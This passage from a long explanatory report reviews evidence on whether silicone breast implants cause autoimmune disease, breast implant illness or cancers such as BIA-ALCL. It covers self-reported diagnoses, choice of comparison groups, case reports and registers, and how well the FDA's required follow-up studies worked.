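The upper limit for all the diseases together is below 1.4, with or without the survey and the Atlanta study. The pooled upper limits for rheumatoid arthritis, lupus and scleroderma are below 2, and only the limit for Sjögren's syndrome exceeds 2. The American Journal of Public Health article likewise concluded that few people could argue for a relative risk above 2 for a well-defined disease. These findings apply mainly to the first ten years or so after surgery, because pooling studies with short follow-up does not lengthen the follow-up.

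Brown (2002) wrote in *Epidemiology of Silicone-Gel Breast Implants* that the FDA had become less concerned about autoimmune disease because the studies indicated no large increase in risk. She added that the studies had not ruled out a small increase or addressed whether silicone might cause an atypical illness.

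## Did later, larger studies show that implants cause autoimmune disease?

Two studies published in 2018 included many more women with implants than any study from the 1990s, and both reported an excess of autoimmune disease. *Silicone breast implants and the risk of autoimmune/rheumatic disorders* (Watad et al., 2018) used an Israeli health-care database to compare 24,651 women with implants to 98,604 without. The odds ratio was 1.22 for having any of the disorders studied, 1.63 (1.26 to 2.11) for scleroderma, and 1.58 (1.26 to 1.97) for Sjögren's syndrome.

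The American figures were far higher. *US FDA Breast Implant Postapproval Studies* (Coroneos, Selber and colleagues, 2019) analysed data on 99,993 patients whom Allergan and Mentor had enrolled in follow-up studies that the FDA required. Among women with silicone implants, Sjögren's syndrome was 8.14 times as common as expected from rates in the general population, scleroderma 7.00 times and rheumatoid arthritis 5.96 times.

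The studies of the 1990s could easily have missed increases as small as the Israeli ones, but not increases as large as the American ones. If implants made rheumatoid arthritis six times as common, Sánchez-Guerrero and colleagues should have found more than 20 confirmed cases among the nurses with implants, but they found three. For scleroderma, the upper confidence limit for the odds ratio in Hochberg's case-control study was 2.13. Either those studies were badly wrong or the American ratios are much too high, and most of the later evidence supports the second explanation.

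### Illness before the implant

In their main analysis, Watad and colleagues counted a diagnosis no matter when it appeared in a woman's records. A woman who developed Sjögren's syndrome at 30 and got implants at 40 would count as having both, though the implants could not have caused the disease.

Autoimmune illness is common before implant surgery. *Autoimmune Disease Outcomes of Women with Breast Implants* (Peterson, O'Byrne and colleagues, 2020), a Mayo Clinic study prompted by the two new reports, identified 835 women who had received implants between 1998 and 2017. Before the operation, 15.4% of them already had an autoimmune condition, compared with 15.2% of women of the same age without implants. Because these rates were almost equal, earlier illness would not have created a false link in that population. It could have created one in Israel if women with these diseases were more likely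 than others to get implants, which the main analysis gives no way to check.

Watad and colleagues also followed a subgroup of 1,797 women with implants and 7,109 without, none of whom had an autoimmune or rheumatic disorder at the start. The hazard ratio for developing one, a relative risk that accounts for when people fall ill, was 1.45 (1.21 to 1.73). In this subgroup the implants came before the disorders, but it included only about 7% of the women in the study.

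It is also unclear what the 1.45 measures. Besides connective-tissue diseases, the list of disorders included an underactive or overactive thyroid, psoriasis, multiple sclerosis, chronic fatigue syndrome and fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread pain. Thyroid disease is common, and doctors often find it with a routine blood test, so women who see doctors more often are more likely to be diagnosed.

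Hoa, Milord and colleagues (2021) obtained separate results for some of these diseases from the Israeli team for their systematic review, *Risk of rheumatic disease in breast implant users*. In the subgroup, the hazard ratio was 2.43 (0.62 to 9.55) for scleroderma, 1.11 (0.22 to 5.50) for Sjögren's syndrome and 2.24 (1.47 to 3.39) for fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome combined. Only the last was statistically significant. The widths of the intervals imply that roughly 160 women with implants developed some disorder, of whom about 35 had fibromyalgia or chronic fatigue syndrome, about three had scleroderma and about two had Sjögren's syndrome.

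The true numbers for scleroderma and Sjögren's may have been somewhat higher, because the researchers stopped following each woman at her first disorder. If she developed a thyroid problem and then scleroderma, they did not count the scleroderma. Even so, the part of the Israeli study that establishes the order of events has very little data on the two diseases the main analysis became known for.

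### Reported and confirmed diagnoses

The FDA publicly disagreed with Coroneos and colleagues. Binita Ashar, who directed its surgical devices division, wrote an editorial in the journal that published their paper. According to RAPS's *FDA Disputes Breast Implant Study* (2018), she objected that they had not accounted for differences in method between the studies, inconsistencies in the data, uneven loss to follow-up, or confounding (other differences between the groups that affect disease risk). In *Statement from Binita Ashar, M.D* (2018), she said that the evidence did not "conclusively demonstrate" a link with connective-tissue disease and that the question needed more evaluation.

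The agency had assessed data from the same follow-up studies in 2011 and found too little information to show a link, so it was partly defending its own judgment. Its objections are still sound, and Coroneos and colleagues had acknowledged the main weaknesses, writing that conclusive evidence would require patient-level data. They worked from the companies' databases and lacked the individual records needed to check a diagnosis, find out whether a woman had been ill before surgery, or adjust for her other risks.

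The two companies also recorded disease differently. One required proof of a doctor's diagnosis, while the other accepted the patient's word (Medical Xpress, 2018). Rheumatoid arthritis was more common than expected with one company's implants and less common with the other's. The difference in record-keeping explains this more easily than a difference in the silicone would.

An earlier study had tested how reliable such self-reports are. Louise Brinton and colleagues at the US National Cancer Institute sent questionnaires to women who had had cosmetic surgery in the 1980s, and compared the 7,234 women with implants with 2,138 who had had other operations, such as liposuction or a facelift. According to The Hospitalist's *Implants and Connective Tissue Disease*, 4.8% of the women with implants and 2.9% of the others reported that a doctor had diagnosed them with rheumatoid arthritis, lupus,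 scleroderma or Sjögren's syndrome. The relative risk was 2.0.

The researchers then tried to check the diagnoses but could obtain only 30 to 40% of the medical records. Two rheumatologists read these without knowing which women had implants, and judged only 17 to 30% of the diagnoses likely to be correct. Among the likely cases, the relative risk for rheumatoid arthritis, scleroderma and Sjögren's syndrome combined was still 2.0. The excess was no longer statistically significant because only 24 cases remained among the women with implants and 4 among the others, which widened the confidence interval to 0.7–5.4. For rheumatoid arthritis alone, the relative risk was 1.3.

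The National Cancer Institute first titled its press release "NCI Study Finds No Long-term Health Effects from Breast Implants". It later changed the title to *NCI Study Finds No Conclusive Evidence that Breast Implants Affect Development* (2004), referring to the development of connective tissue disorders. The new title fits the results much better. Brinton told The Hospitalist that the study had ruled out very large increases in risk but could neither confirm nor refute an association.

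Self-reports seem to be especially unreliable for Sjögren's syndrome, perhaps because its main symptoms, dry eyes and a dry mouth, have many other causes. In Brinton's study, women with implants reported it 11.7 times as often as the other women (2.5 to 54.9), but the rheumatologists thought fewer than half of the reported cases were likely to be Sjögren's. When Balk and colleagues (2016) pooled several studies in *Long-Term Health Outcomes in Women With Silicone Gel Breast Implants*, the combined estimate was 8.21 (2.38 to 28.4) for self-reported cases but only 1.26 (0.36 to 4.46) for confirmed ones.

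According to Hoa and colleagues, the 8.14 reported by Coroneos and colleagues also came from self-reports and had a confidence interval of 6.24 to 10.44. That interval implies about 62 reported cases where fewer than eight were expected, so chance does not explain the excess. But if only 17 to 30% of the reports were correct, as in the records that Brinton's rheumatologists read, there would be 11 to 19 real cases, or 1.4 to 2.4 times the expected number. Misreporting on that scale could account for most of the eightfold excess, though not necessarily all of it.

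Loss of patients from follow-up could account for some of the rest. Only 21% of the women used to calculate the 8.14 figure were still being followed after three years. If sick women were three times as likely as healthy women to stay in touch, the recorded rate of disease could be up to three times too high even if the implants were harmless. Nobody knows whether this happened, and illness might also have made some women less likely to reply.

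Reviewers in the 1990s had blamed publicity for the excess in the survey of health professionals, but they had not measured its effect. Brinton's study also offers some evidence on this. For fibromyalgia, the relative risk was 0.9 among diagnoses made before 1992 and 1.9 among those made in 1992 or later. For chronic fatigue syndrome, it rose from 1.9 to 3.3. News reports could explain these increases if they prompted women with implants to seek or report a diagnosis. But the later diagnoses also came after more years with an implant, so a slow harm could produce the same pattern. For three of the connective-tissue diseases, women with implants had reported more illness even before 1992.

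### Choosing a comparison group

Coroneos and colleagues compared their patients with the general population. Women who choose cosmetic surgery differ from other women in many ways, including how often they see doctors, and these differences can affect how often they are diagnosed. In the Danish study by Fryzek and colleagues, women with implants had 1.9 times the national rate of unspecified rheumatism, a category that includes fibromyalgia and muscle pain. The rate was 1.5 times the national one among women who had had other cosmetic surgery, so much of the apparent excess also occurred in women without implants.

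The expected rate of a rare disease is uncertain. Hoa and colleagues, citing Coroneos and colleagues, put the incidence of scleroderma among American women at 6 per 100,000 a year, almost four times the rate that Gabriel and colleagues assumed in 1994. With the older rate, the ratio of 7.00 would have been about 26, which is implausibly high.

Comparing women from the same area or with similar medical histories avoids some of these problems. Peterson and colleagues matched each of 835 women with implants to three women of the same age and region. They counted an autoimmune condition only if a woman had a hospital stay for it or two separate entries of the diagnosis, and they excluded women who had been ill beforehand. After ten years, 11.0% of the women with implants and 11.3% of the others had developed one of 26 conditions. The hazard ratio was 0.98 (0.75 to 1.27). This does not support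 the Israeli result, although the interval includes an increase in risk of about a quarter.

The largest recent study to find no link, *Risk of autoimmune and rheumatic diseases in breast cancer patients* (Spoor, Mureau and colleagues, 2026), followed 12,262 Dutch breast cancer patients for a median of 12 years. Of these women, 3,082 had a breast reconstructed with silicone implants. The rest had kept the breast, gone without reconstruction, or had a breast reconstructed with their own tissue, according to the Netherlands Cancer Institute, which led the research. After adjustment for age, tumour stage and other treatment, the hazard ratio for an autoimmune or rheumatic disease in women with implants was 1.06 (0.89 to 1.27).

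This design addresses several objections to the earlier studies. The researchers took diagnoses from registries rather than from the women's own reports. Breast cancer patients see doctors regularly whether or not they have implants, so differences in medical attention should matter less. Spoor and colleagues also ran an analysis that allowed for changes in implant exposure over time, and the result was the same. The median follow-up was longer than the average in most studies from the 1990s.

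The study is less informative about connective-tissue disease because its outcome also included inflammatory bowel disease and inflammatory skin conditions. With such a broad outcome, about one woman in 14 received a diagnosis. The overall rate was 62.5 per 10,000 person-years, whereas the figures that Janowsky and colleagues collected for the five main connective-tissue diseases add up to about 4.4. If those five diseases made up the same small share of the Dutch diagnoses, and implants doubled the risk of all five but of nothing else, the combined hazard ratio would be about 1.07, which is almost exactly what Spoor and colleagues found. This result is not evidence of a doubling, but it cannot exclude one.

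Spoor and colleagues also found no statistically significant association with narrower groups of diseases or with any specific condition they examined. This offers little reassurance about the rarest diseases, because the study followed some 3,000 women for about 12 years, or roughly 37,000 person-years. In a group that size, about 0.6 cases of scleroderma would be expected at the older background rate and 2.2 at the newer one. For scleroderma, the study is smaller than the 1998 Swedish study.

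Results from cancer patients also do not necessarily apply to women with cosmetic implants. Hoa and colleagues had warned against combining the two groups without careful adjustment, because cancer and its treatment can themselves cause rheumatic symptoms. Jonathan Spoor called the findings reassuring both for women considering reconstruction and for "anyone who already has silicone implants". The second claim goes further than the data, since the institute estimates that only about a quarter of Dutch women with implants received them in reconstructive surgery after a mastectomy.

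### Breast implant illness

As in the 1990s, many women who blame their implants for poor health have no diagnosed connective-tissue disease. Patients and doctors now use the name "breast implant illness" for complaints such as fatigue, joint pain, memory loss, "brain fog" and rashes. It has no agreed diagnostic criteria, and Ferreira, Barros and Marques (2025) note in *Breast Implant Illness* that more than 100 symptoms have been attributed to it.

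Supporters of the diagnosis point to women who feel better after surgeons remove their implants. Ferreira and colleagues reviewed 33 studies covering 6,048 women and found that 879 of the 1,073 women with results after removal, or 81.9%, reported an improvement. They concluded that the illness is real and has several causes. But the share of women who improved ranged from 27.5% to 100% across studies, and the reviewers acknowledged that a lack of controlled studies makes it hard to know what removal achieves. Hoa and colleagues found that improvement was often temporary. They could not tell whether it came from removal, other treatment, the natural course of the illness or a placebo effect.

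*A Prospective Observational Clinical Cohort of Women with Suspected Breast Implant Illness* (Spit, Azahaf and colleagues, 2024) describes 353 patients at a special clinic in Amsterdam. Their most common symptoms were fatigue, joint and muscle pain, and morning stiffness. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show to what extent implants caused these symptoms.

A separate article, *Breast implant iatrogenics* (Azahaf, Spit and colleagues, 2024), argued that doctors have been too confident that implants are safe. It reported that about two in three women at the clinic improved after their implants were removed. It also argued that cohort studies are poorly suited to rare diseases, and that an autoimmune disease caused by implants might look unusual and so fail to meet the standard diagnostic criteria. The argument about cohort studies is correct, as the calculations for scleroderma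 show. The argument about diagnostic criteria may also be correct, but testing it requires a definition of the disease that does not depend on having an implant, as the Institute of Medicine's 1999 objection implied.

Studies with a comparison group give mixed results, which depend heavily on who is in that group. In the Israeli subgroup, women with implants were about twice as likely as other women in the community to develop fibromyalgia or chronic fatigue syndrome. In Denmark, Fryzek and colleagues compared women with implants to women who had had other cosmetic surgery or a breast reduction, and found a hazard ratio for fibromyalgia of only 1.2 (0.6 to 2.1). Hoa and colleagues still concluded from the studies as a whole that women with implants more often report dry eyes or mouth, muscle pain and fatigue.

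The Dutch group that studied autoimmune disease had already surveyed breast cancer survivors about such complaints. It asked a cohort of 9,590 women about 18 symptoms, and 64.7% replied, according to an abstract published by France's Institut national du cancer. The women had been treated between 2000 and 2015, so most had lived with the results of their surgery for years. The Netherlands Cancer Institute's *No increased risk of health complaints from silicone breast implants* reported that these symptoms were no more common in women with implants.

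A smaller Dutch study, *Breast implant illness in women with implant based reconstruction*, used family doctors' records to compare 254 women who had implants after breast cancer with 487 who had other surgery for the disease. The researchers reached a similar conclusion, finding no evidence of breast implant illness in this group. But in *Breast implant illness revisited* (2025) they cautioned that symptoms might appear after the three years they had studied. That is a serious limitation, because in the studies that Ferreira and colleagues reviewed, symptoms began an average of 6.4 years after surgery.

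Both Dutch studies covered cancer patients, whereas 92.6% of the women in the review by Ferreira and colleagues had implants for cosmetic reasons. Cancer treatment often causes lasting fatigue, pain and trouble concentrating. When these complaints are already common in the comparison group, an additional effect of implants is harder to detect. The results make it unlikely that implants cause many of the symptoms of women who have had reconstructions, but leave more doubt about healthy women who had their breasts enlarged.

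*Study into breast implants after women complain of ill effects* (Comiteau, 2023) reports that the Dutch health ministry has commissioned a four-year study of the illness from Amsterdam UMC and other institutions. The FDA has already changed its advice. In 2018 it said it had no evidence that implants were associated with chronic fatigue, cognitive problems or muscle pain. In September 2020 it recommended that manufacturers mention such symptoms in a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, and in the information women receive before surgery. The recommended warning tells women that other patients have reported these symptoms, which is true whether or not implants cause them.

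### Comparing the old and new intervals

The table compares the later results with those of the 2000 meta-analysis. The diseases covered in the last column differ from study to study, so its figures are only roughly comparable.

| Study | Scleroderma | Sjögren's syndrome | Broader group of diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janowsky and colleagues, without the survey | 1.01 (0.59–1.73) | 1.42 (0.65–3.11) | 0.80 (0.62–1.04) |
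| Fryzek and colleagues | 1.7 (0.4–7.7) | 1.3 (0.3–7.2) | 1.3 (0.9–1.9) |
| Watad and colleagues, all women | 1.63 (1.26–2.11) | 1.58 (1.26–1.97) | 1.22 |
| Watad and colleagues, women healthy at the start | 2.43 (0.62–9.55) | 1.11 (0.22–5.50) | 1.45 (1.21–1.73) |
| Coroneos and colleagues | 7.00 | 8.14 (6.24–10.44) | not calculated |
| Peterson and colleagues | not calculated | not calculated | 0.98 (0.75–1.27) |
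| Spoor and colleagues | no significant increase | no significant increase | 1.06 (0.89–1.27) |

The main Israeli estimates for scleroderma and Sjögren's syndrome both fall within the confidence intervals that Janowsky and colleagues published 18 years earlier. Anyone who read those intervals in 2000, and not only the conclusion, could have seen that a 60% increase in either disease was still possible. The Israeli results therefore conflict with the claim that there was no association, but they are largely consistent with the data behind that claim.

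The two studies agree less closely on the broader groups of diseases. The interval reported by Spoor and colleagues includes the main Israeli estimate of 1.22 but not the 1.45 from the subgroup. If both studies had measured the same thing in the same kind of women, chance would produce a gap as large as that between 1.06 and 1.45 less than once in 50 times. But the Israeli researchers counted thyroid disease and fibromyalgia, while the Dutch researchers counted bowel disease, and all of the Dutch women, but not all of the Israeli women, had had cancer. These differences could explain the gap without either result being wrong.

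Later research has overturned the confidence that no association exists. The Institute of Medicine's committee had seen no reason for more epidemiological research, but researchers have since found associations in some large studies. Hoa and colleagues reviewed 86 studies and concluded that they could not exclude a small increase in scleroderma or rheumatoid arthritis. Their judgment on rheumatoid arthritis rests partly on a pooled estimate of 1.38 (1.06 to 1.80) by Balk and colleagues, though many of the results behind it were poorly adjusted for other differences between the women.

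Later studies support the earlier conclusion that implants do not cause large increases in the risk of autoimmune disease. Nine cohort studies with confirmed new cases of rheumatoid arthritis found no significant increase, and most of their estimates were between 1.3 and 1.9. Studies of lupus found no association. For scleroderma, the cohort studies had too few cases to be conclusive, but three good case-control studies gave a combined odds ratio of 1.02 (0.56 to 1.84). Increases of about sixfold or more appeared in the data of Coroneos and colleagues and, for Sjögren's syndrome, in Brinton's questionnaires and the pooled self-reports of Balk and colleagues, but all these figures relied largely on women's own reports of their diagnoses. Fryzek and colleagues followed women for an average of 13 years and Spoor and colleagues for a median of 12, so the reassurance about autoimmune disease as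 a whole now extends somewhat beyond the first decade.

The evidence is least certain for Sjögren's syndrome. The upper limit was above 3 in the meta-analysis of 2000, and the later upper limit for confirmed cases was 4.46. Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Prospective cohort study of breast implants and the risk of connective-tissue diseases*, followed 3,950 health professionals with implants and found a hazard ratio of 2.78 (1.29 to 5.98). They did not confirm each case, but their questionnaire had been checked against other diagnoses. This makes the result harder to dismiss than ordinary self-reports.

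It is still unclear whether implants have a small causal effect. Modest differences in how often women with and without implants see doctors could produce a relative risk of 1.2, however large the study. A small average effect could also hide a larger one in a few susceptible women. In two studies of scleroderma patients, 13 to 16% of those with antibodies to the enzyme RNA polymerase III had received implants, compared with at most 1.2% of those with either of two other typical antibodies. But patients with RNA polymerase III antibodies are also more likely to have cancer, and breast cancer is a common reason for getting implants.

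A small effect could still matter. If implants raised the risk of scleroderma by 63%, a million women with implants would have 10 to 38 extra cases a year, depending on the background rate. A 22% increase in the much broader group of diseases that Spoor and colleagues counted would mean about 1,400 extra diagnoses a year.

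## Which harm did the early reviews miss?

The early reviews missed BIA-ALCL, the rare lymphoma that researchers have since firmly linked to implants. This cancer of T cells, a type of white blood cell, arises in the capsule, the layer of scar tissue around an implant. It doesn't depend on silicone gel, the focus of the controversy. The usual first sign is a swollen breast, caused by fluid building up more than a year after surgery. Most patients recover once surgeons remove the implant and the capsule, but the cancer can spread, and some women have died of it.

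### The lymphomas in the 1999 report

In their report for the Institute of Medicine, Bondurant and colleagues devoted a chapter to cancer. Most of it dealt with cancers of the breast tissue itself, on which they had plenty of data. None of the nine studies they tabulated showed a significant increase in breast cancer, and some showed a decrease.

The committee discussed lymphoma in a single paragraph. It cited four reports of lymphoma in breasts with implants, published between 1982 and 1997, and noted that the tumours were of several kinds. One of the four, cited as "Krech, 1997", is probably the report by Keech and Creech that doctors now regard as the first description of BIA-ALCL. According to *Current Challenges in Breast Implantation*, the patient in that report had saline implants.

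The same paragraph also mentions two reports of squamous cell carcinoma in the capsule around an implant. The committee wrote that the reports of both cancers were few and "do not constitute evidence for an association". It added that three follow-up studies of women with implants had found no significant increase in lymphomas, and it concluded that the available evidence did not support a link.

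### From the first cases to the recall

Reviewers were still giving similar assurances eight years later. In October 2007, Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2007) announced that a new review had cleared gel implants of serious health risks, including cancer.

In 2008, de Jong and colleagues published the first controlled study of anaplastic large cell lymphoma (ALCL) in the breast, using the Dutch national pathology register. Of 389 lymphomas that had started in the breast, 11 were ALCL, a figure repeated in *Risk of Anaplastic Large-Cell Lymphoma (ALCL) in Cases of Late Seroma Formation* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2021). Five of those 11 patients had implants, compared with 1 of 35 women with other lymphomas of the breast. The odds ratio was 18.2, with a confidence interval of 2.1 to 156.8.

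The Doctor's Channel reported that the five women had received their implants between 1 and 23 years before diagnosis. The researchers estimated that 0.1 to 0.3 cases would arise each year per 100,000 women with implants. The article also quoted a caution that the findings were "preliminary and hypothesis-generating", which was fair for a result based on five women.

On 26 January 2011 the FDA told doctors and the public of a possible link between breast implants and anaplastic large cell lymphoma (ALCL). Its *Reports of Anaplastic Large Cell Lymphoma (ALCL) in Women with Breast Implants* (2011) described 34 published cases and put the worldwide total at about 60, some of which might be duplicates. The agency believed that women with implants had a "very small but increased risk" of the disease, but still considered approved implants reasonably safe. That April, RAND's *Link Between Breast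 Implants and Rare Lymphoma Confirmed, Reassurance on Prognosis Offered* (2011) reported that an expert panel had reviewed 29 cases and accepted the link, but had seen no sign that any one type of implant carried more risk than another.

The World Health Organization recognised BIA-ALCL as a distinct disease in 2016. Two years later, a larger Dutch study, *Breast Implants and the Risk of Anaplastic Large-Cell Lymphoma in the Breast* (de Boer et al., 2018), removed most of the remaining doubt. Of the 43 women it identified with this lymphoma in the breast, 32 had implants and 11 did not. Among 146 women with other lymphomas of the breast, 1 had an implant and 145 did not. The odds ratio is therefore (32 ÷ 11) ÷ (1 ÷ 145), or 421.8.

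That figure is much less precise than it looks. Its confidence interval runs from about 53 to 3,400, and the estimate would have halved if one more woman in the comparison group had had an implant. *Balancing Risk and Reconstruction*, a review of surgical complications, cites another study that put the risk for women with textured implants, which have a roughened shell, at 67.6 times that of the general population. Still, it is hard to think of a bias that could produce even a fiftyfold difference.

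In July 2019, twenty-two years after Keech and Creech described their patient, Allergan recalled its textured implants at the FDA's request. At least 33 women had died by then, according to Fortune (2020), and the FDA soon learned of three more deaths, all in women with Allergan implants.

The table shows how the worldwide number of cases known to the FDA has grown. The figures come from the agency's notices and from Clemens's guide for plastic surgeons, *By the numbers, and what they mean*.

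| Date | Reported cases | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|
| January 2011 | about 60 | not given |
| July 2019 | 573 | 33 |
| January 2020 | 733 | 36 |
| April 2022 | 1,130 | 59 |
| June 2023 | 1,264 | 63 |
| June 2024 | 1,380 | 64 |

The rise does not show that the disease is becoming more common, because doctors have also learned to test for and report it. The median time from last implant to diagnosis was 8 years in the latest count, from the FDA's *Medical Device Reports of Breast Implant-Associated Anaplastic Large Cell Lymphoma*, though more than a third of the reports omitted the time. Some women had had earlier implants, so their total exposure was longer.

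The American Society of Plastic Surgeons' *BIA-ALCL Physician Resources* lists 1,618 cases worldwide as of 30 May 2025. This newer figure cannot be added as another row because the society appears to count differently. It lists only 458 cases in the United States, whereas the FDA had 588 a year earlier.

Estimates of an individual woman's risk vary widely. De Boer and colleagues calculated that 1 in 6,920 women with implants would develop the disease by age 75. The estimates that the American Society of Plastic Surgeons collected up to July 2019 range from 1 in 3,817 to 1 in 30,000. *Anaplastic Large Cell Lymphoma Related to Breast Implant*, a 2025 case report, cites much higher figures of 1 in 559 and 1 in 355 for American patients with textured implants. An average over all women with implants understates the risk to those with the riskiest kind, because it includes many women whose smooth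 implants carry little or no known risk.

### Why the cohort studies missed it

The studies of the 1990s were far too small to detect a disease this rare. Even if Sánchez-Guerrero and colleagues had followed all 1,183 of their nurses with implants to age 75, they would have expected only about 0.17 cases at the Dutch rate.

The three lymphoma studies that the Institute of Medicine's committee cited were not much better. Together they covered 5,288 women with implants and about 48,000 person-years. At the annual rate that the Dutch researchers estimated in 2008, the expected number of cases was between 0.05 and 0.15. All three would probably have found nothing even if implants caused the disease.

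Even if a study had included a case of ALCL, researchers might have overlooked it. *Cancer Risk at Sites Other than the Breast Following Augmentation Mammoplasty* (Brinton, Lubin and colleagues, 2001) covered 13,488 American women with cosmetic implants and reported six non-Hodgkin lymphomas, the large family of cancers that includes ALCL. Rates in the general population would have predicted about eight. The paper did not report ALCL separately, so a case or two would have been hidden in a reassuring total. This dilution was even worse than for scleroderma, because implants can make ALCL in the breast hundreds of times as common without noticeably changing the total number of lymphomas.

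Most of the women in these studies also had smooth implants, which were the wrong kind for detecting this harm. Manufacturers began to roughen the shell so that tissue would grow into it, hoping to prevent the tight, hard scar that often formed around smooth implants. The Institute of Medicine's *Information for Women About the Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (2000) says that most models had a textured shell from the mid-1980s. *Textured-Surface Saline-Filled Silicone Breast Implants for Augmentation Mammaplasty* dates the change to the late 1980s. An older type of implant had a rough coating of polyurethane foam, but only 1.3% of the implants in the study by Brinton and colleagues had this coating.

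Whichever date is used, few women in the early cohorts can have had textured implants for long. The women studied by Brinton and colleagues had their first surgery in late 1982, on average, and the nurses had theirs around 1980. Many of the Swedish women studied by Nyrén and colleagues had surgery late enough to have received textured implants, but the researchers followed them for seven years at most, and the median time to diagnosis is eight years.

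The reassuring results therefore came largely from women with smooth implants, when manufacturers were already selling textured ones. Even a very large study of smooth implants might have found no cases of BIA-ALCL, and it would have been correct about those implants.

### Why case reports and a register found it

Case reports were nearly useless for connective-tissue disease because so many women with implants would have developed it anyway. They are much stronger evidence for this lymphoma, which almost never occurs in the breast by coincidence. According to the FDA, doctors diagnose ALCL in the breast in about 3 in 100 million American women each year. If implants did not affect the risk, a million women with implants would have about one case every 33 years.

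At the same rate, the 5 to 10 million women who had received implants worldwide would have had two to four cases between January 1997 and May 2010, the period of the FDA's literature search. The agency found 34. Even an incomplete count like this can reveal a problem when almost no cases are expected. The real excess was probably larger, because doctors do not publish every case they see and many of the women had their implants for only part of the period.

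The cancer's location also suggested a link to the implant. BIA-ALCL grows in the scar tissue or fluid around the implant, whereas lupus or arthritis in a woman with implants looks much like the same disease in anyone else. Of the 236 ALCL patients in two studies that Hwang and colleagues reviewed, 143 had a build-up of fluid. A surgeon could drain the fluid or remove the scar tissue and send a sample to a pathologist, who could identify the cancer.

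Individual doctors were unlikely to see more than one such patient. But the Dutch register combined diagnoses from the whole country, so researchers could start with the patients and then find out which of them had implants. De Boer and colleagues found 43 cases among diagnoses made over 27 years. They could not have followed enough healthy women to find that many.

A register can only count diseases that it records separately. The main US cancer register did not give BIA-ALCL its own code until 2021, according to *A Rare Case of Breast Implant-Associated Anaplastic Large Cell Lymphoma* (2026). Researchers could make the first estimate of its incidence in the American population only after that.

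As the cases accumulated, researchers could also see which implants were dangerous. De Boer and colleagues knew the surface type of 28 implants in women with the lymphoma. Of these, 82% had a coarse texture, compared with 45% of the implants sold in the Netherlands in recent years. The comparison with sales is essential because a popular surface would appear in many cases even if it were no more dangerous than others.

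In the FDA reports, 73% of the cases involved textured implants and 3% smooth ones, with the rest unspecified. Of the 40 patients with smooth implants, only one had a recorded history with no known textured implant. All 330 cases in a 2023 report from an American patient registry involved a history of textured implants.

The lymphoma may not be limited to textured implants. *A Rare Case of Breast Implant-Associated Anaplastic Large Cell Lymphoma* describes a patient who had only ever had smooth implants, and it cites one study that found similar risks with both surfaces. That finding is hard to reconcile with the registry data, but missing implant histories make it impossible to rule out a risk from smooth implants.

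The filling seems to matter much less than the texture. Of the cases reported to the FDA, 67% involved silicone-filled implants and 26% saline-filled ones. The saline implants that stayed on sale after 1992 could therefore also cause the lymphoma if they were textured.

The number of people a harm affects has little to do with how easily researchers can detect it. The rate estimated in 2008 amounts to one to three cases of BIA-ALCL a year among a million women with implants. The main Israeli estimate implies a larger harm, 10 to 38 extra cases of scleroderma, but researchers still cannot tell whether it exists.

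### What the committee could have known

Bondurant and colleagues knew of four lymphomas, of several kinds, among more than a million American women with implants. No reasonable panel would have announced a new cancer on that evidence. The reviewers' statement that the evidence did not support a link between implants and lymphoma was accurate in 1999.

They went further in another sentence and found "limited evidence" that implants were not associated with cancers outside the breast tissue. The studies they cited provided almost no evidence either way about a lymphoma as rare as this one. They also cited a 1997 review by Brinton and Brown, which warned that researchers had not adequately addressed non-breast cancers or latency.

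The committee did use a better method for sarcoma, another rare cancer, which forms in connective tissue. Silicone and many other materials can cause sarcomas when implanted in rodents, so the committee looked at studies of breast sarcoma in the national cancer register. One of these allowed for a ten-year delay between exposure and disease. The studies found no increase, though the committee acknowledged that national data could miss a small one. The chapter describes no similar search for lymphoma, for which animal experiments had given no such warning. A search of American data might well have failed anyway, because the register had no separate category for the disease.

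The committee could have asked pathologists to report any further cancers found in implant capsules. This would have taken little effort, and the committee could have done it without believing that implants caused the cancers. It was right not to treat the existing reports as proof, but they were still a good reason to look for more cases.

The small absolute risk also affects how harshly to judge the omission. At the Dutch rate, about 145 of every million women with implants would develop BIA-ALCL by age 75, and most would survive. But nobody knew in 1999 that the risk was small, and knowing about the risk earlier would have mattered to women choosing between textured and smooth implants.

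### Squamous cell carcinoma

It is still unclear whether breast implants cause squamous cell carcinoma, the other cancer in the committee's paragraph. In September 2022 the FDA warned of reports of this carcinoma, and of lymphomas other than BIA-ALCL, in the capsules around implants. The FDA knew of fewer than 20 published cases of the carcinoma; the committee had noted two in 1999.

Squamous cell carcinoma usually starts in the skin or the lining of an organ, so finding it in the scar tissue around an implant is suspicious, just as finding a lymphoma there is. But a handful of case reports cannot show how much implants raise the risk, if they do. *Technique-Driven and Patient-Specific Variations in Complications of Mastectomy with Immediate Breast Reconstruction*, a 2026 review, notes that nobody has linked the cases to a particular kind of implant. With so few cases, that is weak reassurance.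 The experts whose findings RAND announced in 2011 had not seen such a link in 29 cases of BIA-ALCL either.

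## Did the follow-up required after approval work?

When the FDA approved gel implants in November 2006, it accepted short studies on condition that the manufacturers carried out long ones. It had data on 715 women with Allergan's implants, followed for four years, and 1,008 with Mentor's, followed for three. These studies were large enough to measure common problems such as hardening and repeat operations, but too small to measure the risk of rare diseases. By the rule of three, if none of 1,008 women develops a disease in three years, its risk over that period is probably below about 1 in 340.

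The FDA therefore ordered each company to run six more studies. The most ambitious was the "Large Study", in which each company would follow about 40,000 women with gel implants for ten years. The women would fill in a questionnaire every year and see a doctor three or four times over the decade. The study was meant to detect connective-tissue disease, cancer, neurological disease, suicide and other outcomes that the approval studies could not address.

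Together, the two Large Studies enrolled more than 83,000 women with gel implants. That exceeded the 62,000 that Gabriel and colleagues had thought necessary to detect a doubling of scleroderma. But the comparison groups were women with saline implants, which also have a silicone shell, so comparing the groups could reveal a harm from the gel but not one from the shell, such as BIA-ALCL. Mentor's comparison group was also far too small to study rare diseases.

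### How many women stayed

Both companies had enrolled enough women by March 2010, but they soon lost touch with many of them. The table shows what the FDA reported in June 2011.

| | Allergan | Mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Women with gel implants, planned | 39,390 | 41,900 |
| Women with gel implants, enrolled | 41,342 | 41,975 |
| Women with saline implants, enrolled | 15,646 | 1,030 |
| Follow-up rate, gel implants | 60.5% at 2 years | 21.1% at 3 years |
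| Follow-up rate, saline implants | 45.1% at 2 years | 9.6% at 3 years |

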